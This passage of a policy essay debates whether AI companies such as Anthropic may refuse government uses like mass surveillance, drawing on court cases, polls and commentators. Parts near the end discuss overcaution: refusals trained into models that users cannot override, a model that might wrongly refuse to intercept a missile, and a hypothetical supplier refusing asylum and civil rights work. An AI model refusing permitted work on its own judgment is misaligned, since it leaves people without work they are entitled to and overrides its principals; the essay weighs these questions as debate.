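Officials said the NSA's surveillance after 2001 was lawful, and the telephone companies that helped had written assurances. A secret court approved the bulk collection of Americans' phone records from 2006, but in 2015 a federal appeals court ruled that Congress had never authorised the collection. An "all lawful uses" clause would have given little protection in those nine years, because the officials who wanted the records were also the first to decide what was lawful.

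Even Thompson wrote that one might have hoped telecom companies would take a stand like Anthropic's. Gantt draws the opposite lesson from history. He points out that public exposure of CIA and FBI spying in the 1970s produced the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978, and argues that private limits are a substitute for that process. But the law came too late to protect the people the agencies had already spied on. A supplier's refusal could protect some people before such a law passes, as long as the company doesn't treat it as a permanent answer.

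A supplier that refuses because it predicts abuse will sometimes be wrong and block useful intelligence work. Its case for refusing is strongest where the harm would be secret and hard to reverse, since courts and voters couldn't easily correct it later.

### A limit that most voters oppose

Wiblin cites a YouGov/Economist poll in which Americans were nearly twice as likely to support AI companies' restrictions on military use as to oppose them, and he questions whether denying people what they want is democratic. The poll is a fair reply to anyone who claims to speak for the public against Anthropic, but public support is a risky basis for a company's authority. Most Americans wanted Apple to unlock the San Bernardino attacker's phone in 2016, so if public support justified Amodei's limits, the lack of it would have counted against Cook's refusal.

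People who defend a right to refuse don't need the poll, because acting on conscience doesn't require majority support. Those who want officials or Congress to decide shouldn't rely on it much either. They trust elections and legislation partly because those processes require someone to weigh a popular demand against its drawbacks.

### Refusing a democracy and selling to a dictatorship

Amodei says Anthropic gave up several hundred million dollars in revenue by cutting off firms linked to the Chinese Communist Party. Google's example is more awkward, because in 2018 it decided not to renew its work on the Pentagon's Project Maven while developing a censored search app for China.

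Selling to an authoritarian state while refusing a democracy weakens a company's claim to be acting on conscience, but it isn't always hypocritical. A lab could reasonably sell school software to an authoritarian state and refuse to build a surveillance system for a democracy, because the uses differ. It would be hypocritical to sell both governments the same surveillance system with stricter rules for the democracy. Congress can deal with part of the problem through export controls, which don't depend on anyone's sincerity.

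In 1971 the Supreme Court held that American draft law excused people on grounds of conscience only if they opposed all war, not just a particular one. Amodei would have failed that test, since he supports most military uses of AI. But a seller normally has much more freedom than a conscript, and can turn down a contract without being a pacifist.

### A contract that forbids and a model that refuses

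Rozenshtein has long objected to private companies that constrain the government through product design. The objection seems stronger for a trained refusal than for a contract term. In an emergency, the military can break a contract and defend itself afterwards, but an officer using the model can't override its refusal.

Contract terms that limit how a government uses AI can be hard to enforce. Gantt doubts that a federal court would stop a president from using AI in a military operation, even if the operation broke the contract. If so, the limits depend on the government's good faith and give people little protection when it acts in bad faith.

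The D.C. Circuit treated training as a way for Anthropic to enforce its contract, which shows how easily the two can be confused. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, the court also counted the updates that Anthropic could in theory send. But training can also remove restrictions. Anthropic had trained its government models to handle classified material that the commercial version might refuse.

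A refusal trained into a model is easier to defend if the supplier discloses it and the buyer can test it before signing, because the buyer can then treat it as part of the product's specification. A hidden refusal would justify the Pentagon's fear of a private veto. Even with a disclosed refusal, the model may refuse in cases it wasn't meant to. A source told Axios that AI companies don't fully understand how their models will respond in some situations, so a model trained never to kill autonomously might also refuse to intercept a missile.

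### A refusal with the opposite aim

Rozenshtein imagines a new administration in 2029 whose supplier, xAI, refuses to support asylum processing or civil rights enforcement. Many people who praised Amodei would call that sabotage, and many who called him arrogant would defend xAI's refusal as a matter of conscience. Anthropic's brief cites a case that divides people in a similar way. In *Burwell v. Hobby Lobby* (2014), the Supreme Court let a family-owned chain of craft shops refuse, on religious grounds, to pay for some contraceptives for its employees.

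Whether a refusal deserves praise can reasonably depend on its aim. Protecting Americans from mass surveillance is a better reason to refuse a government than making it harder for refugees to claim asylum, at least for people who hold those values. But a right to refuse without retaliation has to protect companies that refuse for either reason, or it only protects leaders with the right opinions. Wiblin makes a related point that people may care about both who decides and what they decide.

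Each of the three views leads to an uncomfortable result in the imagined xAI case. If officials decide every lawful use, the new president can insist on asylum processing, but the current one can insist on any surveillance his lawyers approve. If companies may refuse, xAI can keep its limit, and the government must find another supplier while applicants wait. If Congress decides, it could require civil rights work as a condition of federal contracts, but a different majority could drop the condition or write a worse one.

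The case for letting xAI refuse is much stronger if the agency already has a second supplier, because the refusal then does the public little harm. The same was true of Anthropic once the Pentagon had other suppliers for its classified systems. Any one executive's limits then posed less of a threat to elected government, but they also gave less protection against it.
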